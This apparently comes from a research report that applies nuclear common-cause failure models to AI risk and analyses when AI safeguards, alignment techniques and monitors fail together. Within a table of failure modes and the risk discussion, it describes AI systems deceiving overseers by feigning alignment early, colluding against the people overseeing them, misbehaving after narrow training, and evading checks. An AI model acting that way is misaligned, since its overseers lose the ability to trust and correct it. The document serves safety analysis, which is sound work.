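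The root cause of a failure is often difficult to find. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an NRC example of a pump that fails because of high humidity. The pump was vulnerable because maintenance staff had not sealed its control cabinet properly, and a steam leak then triggered the failure by filling the room with moisture. Humidity is the proximate cause, meaning the condition an investigator can readily identify. The NRC's database has room for only one cause per event, and coders usually enter the proximate one. Their coding is also sometimes inconsistent. For one event, they recorded a manufacturing error as the cause of the event as a whole, but ordinary wear as the cause for one of the three components involved.

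With that caution, Ma and Kvarfordt found that design was the most frequent cause and the most frequent coupling factor between 1997 and 2020. Better maintenance would have helped more often than any other defence, including more monitoring and more diverse equipment.

### From the beta factor to the alpha factor

The simplest model adds a single number to the ordinary failure probability. Let Q be the probability that a component fails on demand, from any cause. The beta factor, β, is the share of that probability that comes from causes that disable every component in the group:

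independent part = (1 − β) × Q

common-cause part = β × Q

Take three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1, with a beta factor of 0.1. The independent part is 0.09 for each safeguard, and the common-cause part is 0.01 for all of them together. So

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

Multiplying the three failure probabilities would have given 0.001. About 93% of the sum comes from the common cause, although that cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures. The sum ignores the tiny chance that the safeguards fail in both ways at once.

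This changes the value of adding safeguards. The failure probability is 1.8% with two safeguards, 1.07% with three and 1.01% with four, and further copies cannot bring it below 1%. Halving beta would reduce the figure for three safeguards to about 0.6%. The two calculations also differ by a larger factor when the equipment is more reliable. For three parts that each fail once in a thousand demands, assuming independence gives one triple failure in a billion demands, while a beta factor of 0.1 gives one in 10,000.

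A weakness of the beta factor is that a shared cause always takes out everything. The multiple Greek letter model allows it to stop partway. Beta becomes the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables at least one other. Gamma, γ, is the probability that a cause that has disabled at least one other disables at least two others, and larger groups need further letters. In a group of three, let Q₁ be the probability that a particular component fails alone, Q₂ that a particular pair fails from one cause, and Q₃ that all three do. Then

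Q₁ = (1 − β) × Q

Q₂ = ½ × β × (1 − γ) × Q

Q₃ = β × γ × Q

The half appears because each component belongs to two pairs. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the shared cause disables all three safeguards with probability 0.005 instead of 0.01. The analyst then has to add the other ways of losing all three, such as a pair failing from one cause while the third safeguard fails by itself:

P(all three fail) ≈ Q₃ + Q₁³ + 3Q₁Q₂ + 3Q₂² = 0.0064

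The alpha factor model, which the NRC now uses, is easier to fit to records because it counts events. If nₖ is the number of failure events that involved exactly *k* components in a group of *m*, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose a type of paired pump has had 100 failure events, of which 98 disabled one pump and 2 disabled both. Then α₂, the fraction of events that disabled both pumps, is 0.02. Beta, the fraction of individual pump failures that occurred in those events, is about 0.04, or 4 out of 102. People who move between the models can easily be wrong by a factor of two if they overlook this difference.

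To get back to probabilities in a group of three, the analyst computes A = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃, which is the average number of components lost per event, and then

Q₁ = (α₁ / A) × Q

Q₂ = (α₂ / A) × Q

Q₃ = 3 × (α₃ / A) × Q

These formulas apply when staff test all the components at the same time. If staff test the components in turn, each round of tests gives three chances to detect a shared fault instead of one, so the estimate of Q₃ is about a third as large.

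Ma and Kvarfordt give generic alpha factors, averaged over many kinds of American reactor equipment, of 0.0144 for α₂ and 0.0047 for α₃ in a group of three. With those factors, three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together with a probability of about 0.0027. A beta of 0.1 is therefore rather pessimistic by the standards of nuclear hardware, but 0.0027 is still more than two and a half times the probability if the safeguards failed independently.

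### Shock models

The Greek letters and alpha factors describe how often failures coincide but contain no account of why. Shock models start from events that strike a group of components. In the binomial failure rate model, components fail independently at some rate, and shocks also arrive from time to time. Each shock disables each component with probability *p*, as though by separate coin tosses. If the probability of a shock over some period is μ, a particular set of *k* components out of *m* fails from it, and the rest survive it, with probability

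μ × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

Many versions add a lethal shock that disables everything, which on its own would bring back the beta factor model.

Suppose the three safeguards again each have an independent failure probability of 0.09, and a shock arrives with probability 0.02 and disables each safeguard half the time. Shocks then account for one percentage point of each safeguard's failure probability, as the common cause did in the beta factor example, but the result is different.

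| Model for three safeguards, each failing about 10% of the time | P(all three fail) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0010 |
| Alpha factors at the American nuclear average | 0.0027 |
| Binomial failure rate (shock disables each half the time) | 0.0040 |
| Multiple Greek letter (β = 0.1, γ = 0.5) | 0.0064 |
| Beta factor (β = 0.1) | 0.0107 |

An analyst who knows only how often each safeguard fails can't choose between these rows, and the highest value is more than ten times the lowest. The choice depends on how many safeguards a shared cause disables when it occurs.

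The hidden driver in the five-pathway example worked like a binomial shock, because when the driver was in its bad state, each pathway had a separate chance of occurring.

The most general model of this family is the one that the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967. It gives every possible combination of components its own shock, arriving at its own constant rate. For two components there are three shocks: one that destroys only component 1 (rate λ₁), one that destroys only component 2 (λ₂), and one that destroys both (λ₁₂). The probability that component 1 lasts beyond time *s* and component 2 beyond time *t* is

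exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

The last term uses the later of the two times because the joint shock must not occur before then. Component 1 fails at a total rate of λ₁ + λ₁₂, so the same parameters determine both the marginal probabilities and the dependence. While both components are working, the probability that the next failure disables both is λ₁₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂).

The Marshall–Olkin model allows a different rate for every shock, so the components need not be alike. But it has 2ⁿ − 1 rates for *n* components, or 7 for three, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. In practice an analyst sets most of them to zero and keeps the shocks that have a plausible mechanism. The model also produces only positive dependence, so it cannot represent a policy such as tight control over access, which makes misuse less likely and the seizure of power more likely.

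### What American reactor records contain

The alpha factor model mixes all causes together, which is fine for an average over a plant's lifetime. But the NRC also grades particular lapses at particular plants, and there the industry objected. If a pump has failed because of the heat in its room, the chance that its twin will fail too should not include the contribution of badly written procedures. In response, researchers developed the causal alpha factor model, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe. It sorts every failure event into one of five groups by cause:

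- component (wear, corrosion and other internal faults)
- design (including errors in manufacture and installation)
- environment (heat, fire, debris and the like)
- human (mistakes in operation or maintenance, and inadequate procedures)
- other, which includes unknown causes

Each group *i* then gets its own alpha factor, the share of failure events from that cause that involved exactly *k* components:

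αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nᵢ

The overall alpha factor is the average of the five, weighted by each group's share of all failure events.

Among failures to start in pairs of motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of events disable both pumps. The figure is 1.52% for design causes, 1.94% for human causes and 3.47% for environmental ones. The overall figure is lower than all three because it includes the many failures with internal or unknown causes, which rarely spread to the second pump. The cause of a failure therefore helps predict whether the other pump has failed too. An environmental failure is over three times as likely as an average one to have disabled both.

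These percentages look more precise than they are. Ma and Kvarfordt's data for pumps that failed to start, from 2006 to 2020, contain about 340 independent failures and only 4 common-cause events, so at least one of the five groups had none. The estimates therefore depend heavily on priors, which are starting values that analysts take from a wider set of equipment and then update with the pump data. Wishart and colleagues, who work for EPRI and Westinghouse, found that about a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning that the top of the plausible range is more than about 20 times the central value. For 5% of the estimates, the error factor is above 10,000. They would treat any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined and ask experts instead. Their employers have an interest in how the NRC grades plants, but the sparseness of the data is not in dispute.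 Ma and colleagues also prefer a different refinement, which sorts the priors by component type (pumps, valves, generators, strainers and others) instead of by cause, and they report no current plans for more research on the causal version.

The data are also getting sparser.

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Events in which every component in the group failed completely |
|---|---|---|---|
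| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The final period covers only four years, but the yearly rate still fell by a factor of ten. This is excellent news for reactor safety, though it makes statistical estimation harder. Ma and colleagues call the shortage of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates and think the field may need a new method.

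The fall has also made old data misleading. Ma and Kvarfordt describe how updates moved the start of the data from 1980 to 1985, 1991, 1997 and then 2006, mostly to leave out earlier years with many more events. The generic share of failure events that disable both members of a pair fell from about 4% in 1991–2005 to about 2% in the overlapping period 1997–2015, so shared failures were becoming rarer even relative to single ones.

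The number of common-cause events depends partly on how failure is defined. Wishart and colleagues point out that in about a third of the events from 2006 to 2020, a setting had drifted outside its permitted range. They doubt that these belong in a record of failures, because the equipment might still have worked.

### Applying the models to AI

A reactor's duplicate pumps are redundant, so the plant is safe as long as enough of them work. AI pathways are alternative routes to disaster, and any one of them is enough to cause it. A common-cause term therefore lowers the probability that at least one occurs, as the shared driver did. With a beta factor of 0.1, that probability falls from 22.6% to about 21% for the five 5% pathways. In an AI risk model, the safeguards along a single pathway correspond to the redundant pumps, so the beta factor and related models belong there, under the AND gates.

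Analysts can ask separately about causes and coupling factors in AI systems, much as they do in nuclear plants. Suppose a filter blocks harmful requests and a monitor watches what users do with the answers. An analyst can ask whether both run on the same underlying language model (shared design), whether one team wrote the instructions for both (shared procedures), and whether both have to be ready by the same launch date (shared environment). The analyst can answer these questions without failure data and use the answers to find remedies, such as the second kind of trip device that provided protection at Salem when a second breaker could not.

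Some shared weaknesses should go directly into the fault tree. As nuclear plants replace analogue controls with digital ones, a single software fault may disable equipment in several different systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish this from the failure of redundant copies of the same software, and recommend modeling it explicitly as a dependence on the control system. Monitoring at the imaginary AI developer is a similar shared weakness, because its failure appeared in the cut sets for both misuse and escape. An analyst who drew that failure once and connected it to both branches would not need a beta factor for it.

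Wishart and colleagues make a related point about extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's cooling water intake. Between 2006 and 2020 this type of cause produced 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures. The resulting alpha factor for a pair is 0.219, about ten times the generic value. But the same debris can force the reactor to shut down and disable the equipment needed afterwards, so the equipment failures are not independent of the shutdown. Wishart and colleagues therefore want analysts to start an event tree with the debris and treat the equipment failures as its consequences. A sudden jump in AI capability seems closer to the debris than to a worn latch. It can start an attack and weaken the safeguards against that attack at the same time, so an average beta factor would understate the danger in the year of the jump.

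Shock models can also link the pathways themselves, if the analyst uses them to find the probability of at least one catastrophe. Suppose, with invented rates, that separate causes produce catastrophic misuse of AI at a rate of 3% a year and catastrophic loss of control at 1%. Thieves also steal a powerful AI model at a rate of 1% a year, and the theft leads to both catastrophes, because criminals can use the stolen copy and nobody monitors it. Over ten years, the Marshall–Olkin model gives a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe and a 12% chance of both. Treating the two as independent, with the same marginal probabilities, gives 45% and 6%. To use the model, the analyst has to name the theft as an event with its own rate, and someone can then ask what it would cost to prevent. The model is less suitable for a shared driver that builds up slowly, such as competition between developers,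 because shocks are instantaneous. A model in which the driver has good and bad states fits that case better.

Other assumptions of the nuclear models fail for AI. The alpha factor formulas require symmetric components, each with the same probability of failure. The NRC applies these formulas to groups of parts that are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. A refusal-trained model, a sandbox and a government inspector have almost nothing in common physically, and no single failure probability describes all three.

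For unlike parts, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, examined a scheme called the general dependency model. It assigns three numbers to each cause: the probability that the cause is present, the probability that it spreads from one component to another (the coupling strength), and each component's fragility, which is its chance of failing when exposed. Suppose that a developer rushes its safety work in 20% of years, that a rush affecting one safeguard spreads to the other 80% of the time, and that rushed work defeats the filter half the time and the sandbox a fifth of the time. The rush then defeats the filter in 10% of years and the sandbox in 4%, and defeats both in about

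0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.6%

of years, four times the 0.4% that independence would give. The study nevertheless rejected the model for the NRC's reactor models, because the software would be complex and some of the numbers can't be observed. The objection about software matters less for AI, where an analyst might have a dozen safeguards to connect instead of a whole power plant. The objection about data is at least as serious.

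Nuclear estimates are also specific to the setting that produced them. The NRC's events come from single reactor units, and Ma and colleagues report a concern that applying the same alpha factors across neighbouring units would overstate the risk, because coupling is probably weaker between units than within one. Likewise, an AI company that learned how often two of its own safeguards fail together could not assume the same rate for one of its safeguards and a competitor's.

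The assumption of stable failure rates was already doubtful for reactors, even though their equipment changes slowly. Reactor analysts now use a moving 15-year window of data. For AI, a 15-year window would include years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A window short enough to contain only comparable systems might be a few months long and would contain very few double failures.

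Even if a developer logged 30 occasions on which at least one of two safeguards failed, and the two never failed together, the data would still be compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true share of double failures of nearly 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such occasions, again with no double failures. The record might also miss some failures. At Salem, the first double failure went unnoticed because the operators had already shut the reactor down, and an AI safeguard that fails silently while another one holds could go unnoticed in the same way.

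Even without counts, the beta factor can show how much assumptions about shared causes of failure matter. For three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, a beta of 0.02 gives a 0.3% chance that all three fail, and a beta of 0.5 gives 5%. A developer that claims a figure near 0.1% is assuming that its safeguards share almost no causes of failure, and reviewers can ask for evidence of that.

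## Safeguards that fail together

A beta factor measures how often safeguards fail together but does not identify the conditions in which they do. How well defence in depth works depends on those conditions. Defence in depth means stacking several protections, each of which should be enough alone, so that a system stays safe when some fail. The psychologist James Reason compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

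Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the techniques fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they fail in exactly the same conditions, that probability is still 0.1, and a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 would be ten times safer than all ten combined. AI companies rely on combining safeguards in this way. According to Dung and Mai, OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work, and Google DeepMind appeals to it against misuse.

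### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, unlike pumps of the same design, which may wear out at different times. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the assumption that independently written programs would also fail independently.

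In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from a specification already debugged in an earlier experiment and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their output with a reference program's. They estimated that a million unusual radar events represented about twenty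 years of real use.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities could still fail on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases, although it failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

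Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always at a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

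*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that three-version systems built from these programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, though some were worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for other applications, and their programs were short. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing it.

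### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A theory of why separate work does not produce independent failures already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the whole population of programmers who might write a given program. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on it, which later researchers call the input's difficulty. If chance selects both the programmers and the input, then

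P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. Independence would give only E[θ]². The variance is positive unless practically every input is equally hard. So two programmers who never communicate will still, on average, write programs that fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. The hidden driver in the five-pathway example worked the same way, with the state of the world in place of the input.

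The three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time show how large the effect can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of dangerous requests are ordinary, and each safeguard misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses 55% of those. The average is still 10%, but

P(all three fail) = 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 0.0168

The probability that all three safeguards fail on a request is about 0.017, which is 17 times the 0.001 it would be if they failed independently. Hard requests account for 99% of these joint failures. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would stop fewer than half of the hard requests that got past the other three.

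In Eckhardt and Lee's own example, which also uses an invented distribution of difficulty, each version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Reaching one failure in a billion runs takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

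Under majority voting, adding versions can make failure more likely. An input that defeats 60% of versions defeats about 65% of three-version majorities, and that share rises as the panel grows. This problem affects a panel of AI judges that decides by majority vote, but not safeguards that can each block a request alone.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team must use method A and another must use method B, perhaps with different programming languages or test procedures, each method has its own difficulty function, and

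P(both versions fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes the pair safer than two independent versions would be.

Suppose that each of the three safeguards finds a different 10% of requests hard, with no overlap. Each still misses 55% of its hard requests, 5% of the rest and 10% overall, but now

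P(all three fail) = 3 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.05² + 0.7 × 0.05³ = 0.0005

That is half the figure for independent safeguards and about one thirty-third of the figure for safeguards that tend to fail on the same requests. Testing each safeguard alone would give the same 10% in every case.

Such methods are much harder to find than to describe. Littlewood and colleagues report that the 1989 analysis found positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They call that experiment rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. A weaker result is more useful in practice. If the methods are equally reliable, a pair of versions from different methods should do better on average than a pair from one method.

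If one method is much less reliable than the other, two versions from the better method may be safer than one from each. Managers also rarely know which inputs a method handles badly. Separation can also weaken other safeguards. Airbus uses diverse software in some of its flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

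### Seven alignment techniques and how they fail

Dung and Mai ask whether techniques for aligning AI systems have different weaknesses. They consider seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may then perform better than its supervisor.
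- AI debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it to change behavior.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, training puts their combined skill into a stronger AI, and the cycle repeats.

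A failure mode, in their usage, is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They pick seven of these as well:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to bear the technique's cost, especially in lost performance.
- Capability jumps: AI abilities become extreme or rise suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
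- Collusion: AIs that should check one another work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalization: a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai judge the technique prone to the failure mode. A question mark means that they are unsure or that their own table and text are inconsistent.

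| | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
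| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | ? | ? | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization fit easily into the way companies already train models, and they fail in nearly the same conditions. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows in the table. If the table is right, adding both to RLHF covers no condition that RLHF doesn't already cover. Dung and Mai explain the overlap by arguing that all three adjust a pretrained model through feedback and so need evaluation to be easier than the task itself.

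Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous generalization, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose model. Debate's good rating on deception comes from formal results in which honest strategies win under idealized assumptions, so debate's reliability in practice is an open question.

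Scientist AI and iterated amplification have a high safety tax but few other weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such work because private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance. The safety tax is an odd entry in the table because a high tax mainly stops developers from using a technique, rather than making it fail in use. It could still remove several safeguards at once if they all have a high tax.

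The whole table rests on judgment. Dung and Mai ran no experiments for their analysis, which they call "highly exploratory and uncertain". They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which may have quite different weaknesses. A "yes" in two rows does not determine how strongly the two techniques' failures are correlated. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it marks a condition as hard for both techniques without showing how hard it is or how often it arises. If early deception defeated RLHF 90% of the time and representation engineering 20% of the time, both would get a "yes", but adding representation engineering would still help a great deal. The table is more useful as a list of experiments to run than as an input to a probability model.

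Their advice on research priorities does not depend on the individual entries. They argue that a technique that fails in different cases from existing techniques is often worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one, leaves a 2% chance.

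### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured shared errors in AI models, though on programming tasks and exam questions, not on alignment techniques. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models from several developers with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial screening. On a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Most of the errors came from especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and more than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

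In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among AI-written programs, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when companies use AI to write, defend and attack-test the same software, all three stages may miss the same defect.

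*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models than either of these programming studies. It used the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

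Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that pattern continues, buying safeguards from several leading developers will provide less diversity as their models improve.

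Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the wrong answer as right, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. (The same problem affects AI forecasts, because several models that agree may simply be making the same error.)

However, how often models agree on a wrong answer is an imperfect guide to how often safeguards fail together. A filter that either blocks a request or lets it through can miss a dangerous request in only one way, so two filters that both miss it always make the same error. The important number is how often both filters miss, and the 60% figure doesn't measure that because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

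In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the more basic objection that any claim of excess agreement depends on a baseline for how much agreement to expect. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Suppose two models each answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model is right 70% of the time. For the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong, a baseline based only on this overall accuracy would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. The true figure is 66%, even if the models are independent on every question.

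To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used a model from educational testing, item response theory:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = Φ(aᵢ × sⱼ + dᵢ)

In this formula, sⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ sets how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. When the baseline accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

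The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found no apparent excess correlation, because a quirk shared by all the models looked like question difficulty. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. They therefore say they cannot tell whether HELM's models are independent apart from question difficulty or too similar to one another for the test to detect their similarity. On Hugging Face, some monoculture remained, in clusters that seemed to follow model families and developers more than subject specialties. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

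For safeguards, I-want-to-know-why questions of this kind matter less than they do for measuring monoculture.

When two filters both miss a hard request, they have failed together, whether the request would defeat any model or only models with similar training. Eckhardt and Lee's formula counts difficulty as a cause of joint failure, so putting difficulty in the baseline removes it from the estimate of monoculture but not from the risk. A filter from another company might help if the weakness comes from shared training, but it will not help if the request is hard for every model.

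### What real diversity would require

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically when several models that each sort cases into two classes can avoid sharing a blind spot. It distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the training data. Retraining on the same data can fix the random errors, because another run may get the case right, but it does little about gaps in the data, which affect every run.

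Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to an unusual type. A random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of that type, in which case every model trained on the sample may get such cases wrong. Reducing this chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600 cases, and training more models on the same sample does not reduce it. These figures do not apply to language models, which learn from far larger and messier collections of text, but models that different companies train on much the same public text may well share its gaps.

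A more promising approach is to give safeguards different information. Engineers call this functional diversity. For example, they equip aircraft with instruments that estimate speed from different physical principles. An AI developer could combine a filter that reads requests with a check on the customer's identity, which does not depend on how the customer words a request. A limit on which systems an agent can reach may hold even if no monitor detects what the agent is planning. Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that even functionally diverse systems fail independently, because their designers may still find the same situations hard.

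Developers therefore have to measure joint failures. Knight and Leveson could do so because they ran every program on every case. An AI developer would likewise have to send each test request to every safeguard separately, since a log that stops at the first block does not record whether the next safeguard would have worked. By Littlewood and colleagues' statistical rule, a developer who sees no joint failures in about 4,600 tests can be 99% confident that they occur less than once in 1,000 requests. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

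Automated testing makes it practical to run thousands of trials on AI safeguards, and perhaps millions. But the results apply only if the test requests resemble real ones, and opponents who search for shared weaknesses will concentrate on the requests that every safeguard handles poorly.

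## Capability jumps and race pressure as shared causes

Hard inputs make the safeguards on a single pathway fail together. Conditions further upstream link different pathways. Almost every account of AI risk mentions two such conditions, sudden gains in what models can do and competition between developers. The table shows how each probably affects five pathways.

| Pathway | Capability jump | Race pressure |
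|---|---|---|
| Misuse for hacking | Up at first, because attacks take less skill; perhaps down later, if defenders use the same models | Up, because developers spend less time testing filters |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Up, and defences respond slowly | Up, because developers release models before they understand what the models can do |
| Loss of control | Up, because a misbehaving model can do more damage and evade more checks | Up, because developers hand work to models before they can supervise it |
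| Automated escalation between states | Up, because armed forces can automate more decisions | Up, because each side fears being slower |
| Lasting dominance by one project | Up, if one developer makes the jump alone | Down, as long as rivals stay close |

Measurements support the capability column, though none are measurements of catastrophes. The evidence for the race column comes from game theory, some clauses in company documents and a few episodes from 2026.

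### Do dangerous abilities rise together?

Benchmark results suggest that AI abilities usually improve together, so a capability jump could drive several catastrophe pathways at once. If hacking skill improved alone, it would mainly drive the pathways that involve hacking. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI by treating benchmarks as the tests and model releases as the people. In data on 39 models from 2019 to 2025, all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks are positive.

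Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so category makes surprisingly little difference. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this agreement to combine 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single score predicts a model's individual benchmark results very well. The largest remaining pattern is how much a model resembles Anthropic's Claude.

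Scores on any two benchmarks that cover a long period are correlated partly because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two abilities have nothing in common except that both improve by 10 points a year, and that each model's scores vary randomly around these trends with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the two abilities would be 0.84 among models spread evenly over four years, but 0.25 among models from a single year.

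Both figures are useful in a risk model. The lower one applies to whether a model that is unusually good at hacking for its date will also be unusually good at biology. The higher one applies to estimating the risk in 2028, because we don't know how fast the trend will run until then. If it runs fast, every ability that follows it will arrive early, so the trend makes the pathways dependent on one another even if nothing else connects them.

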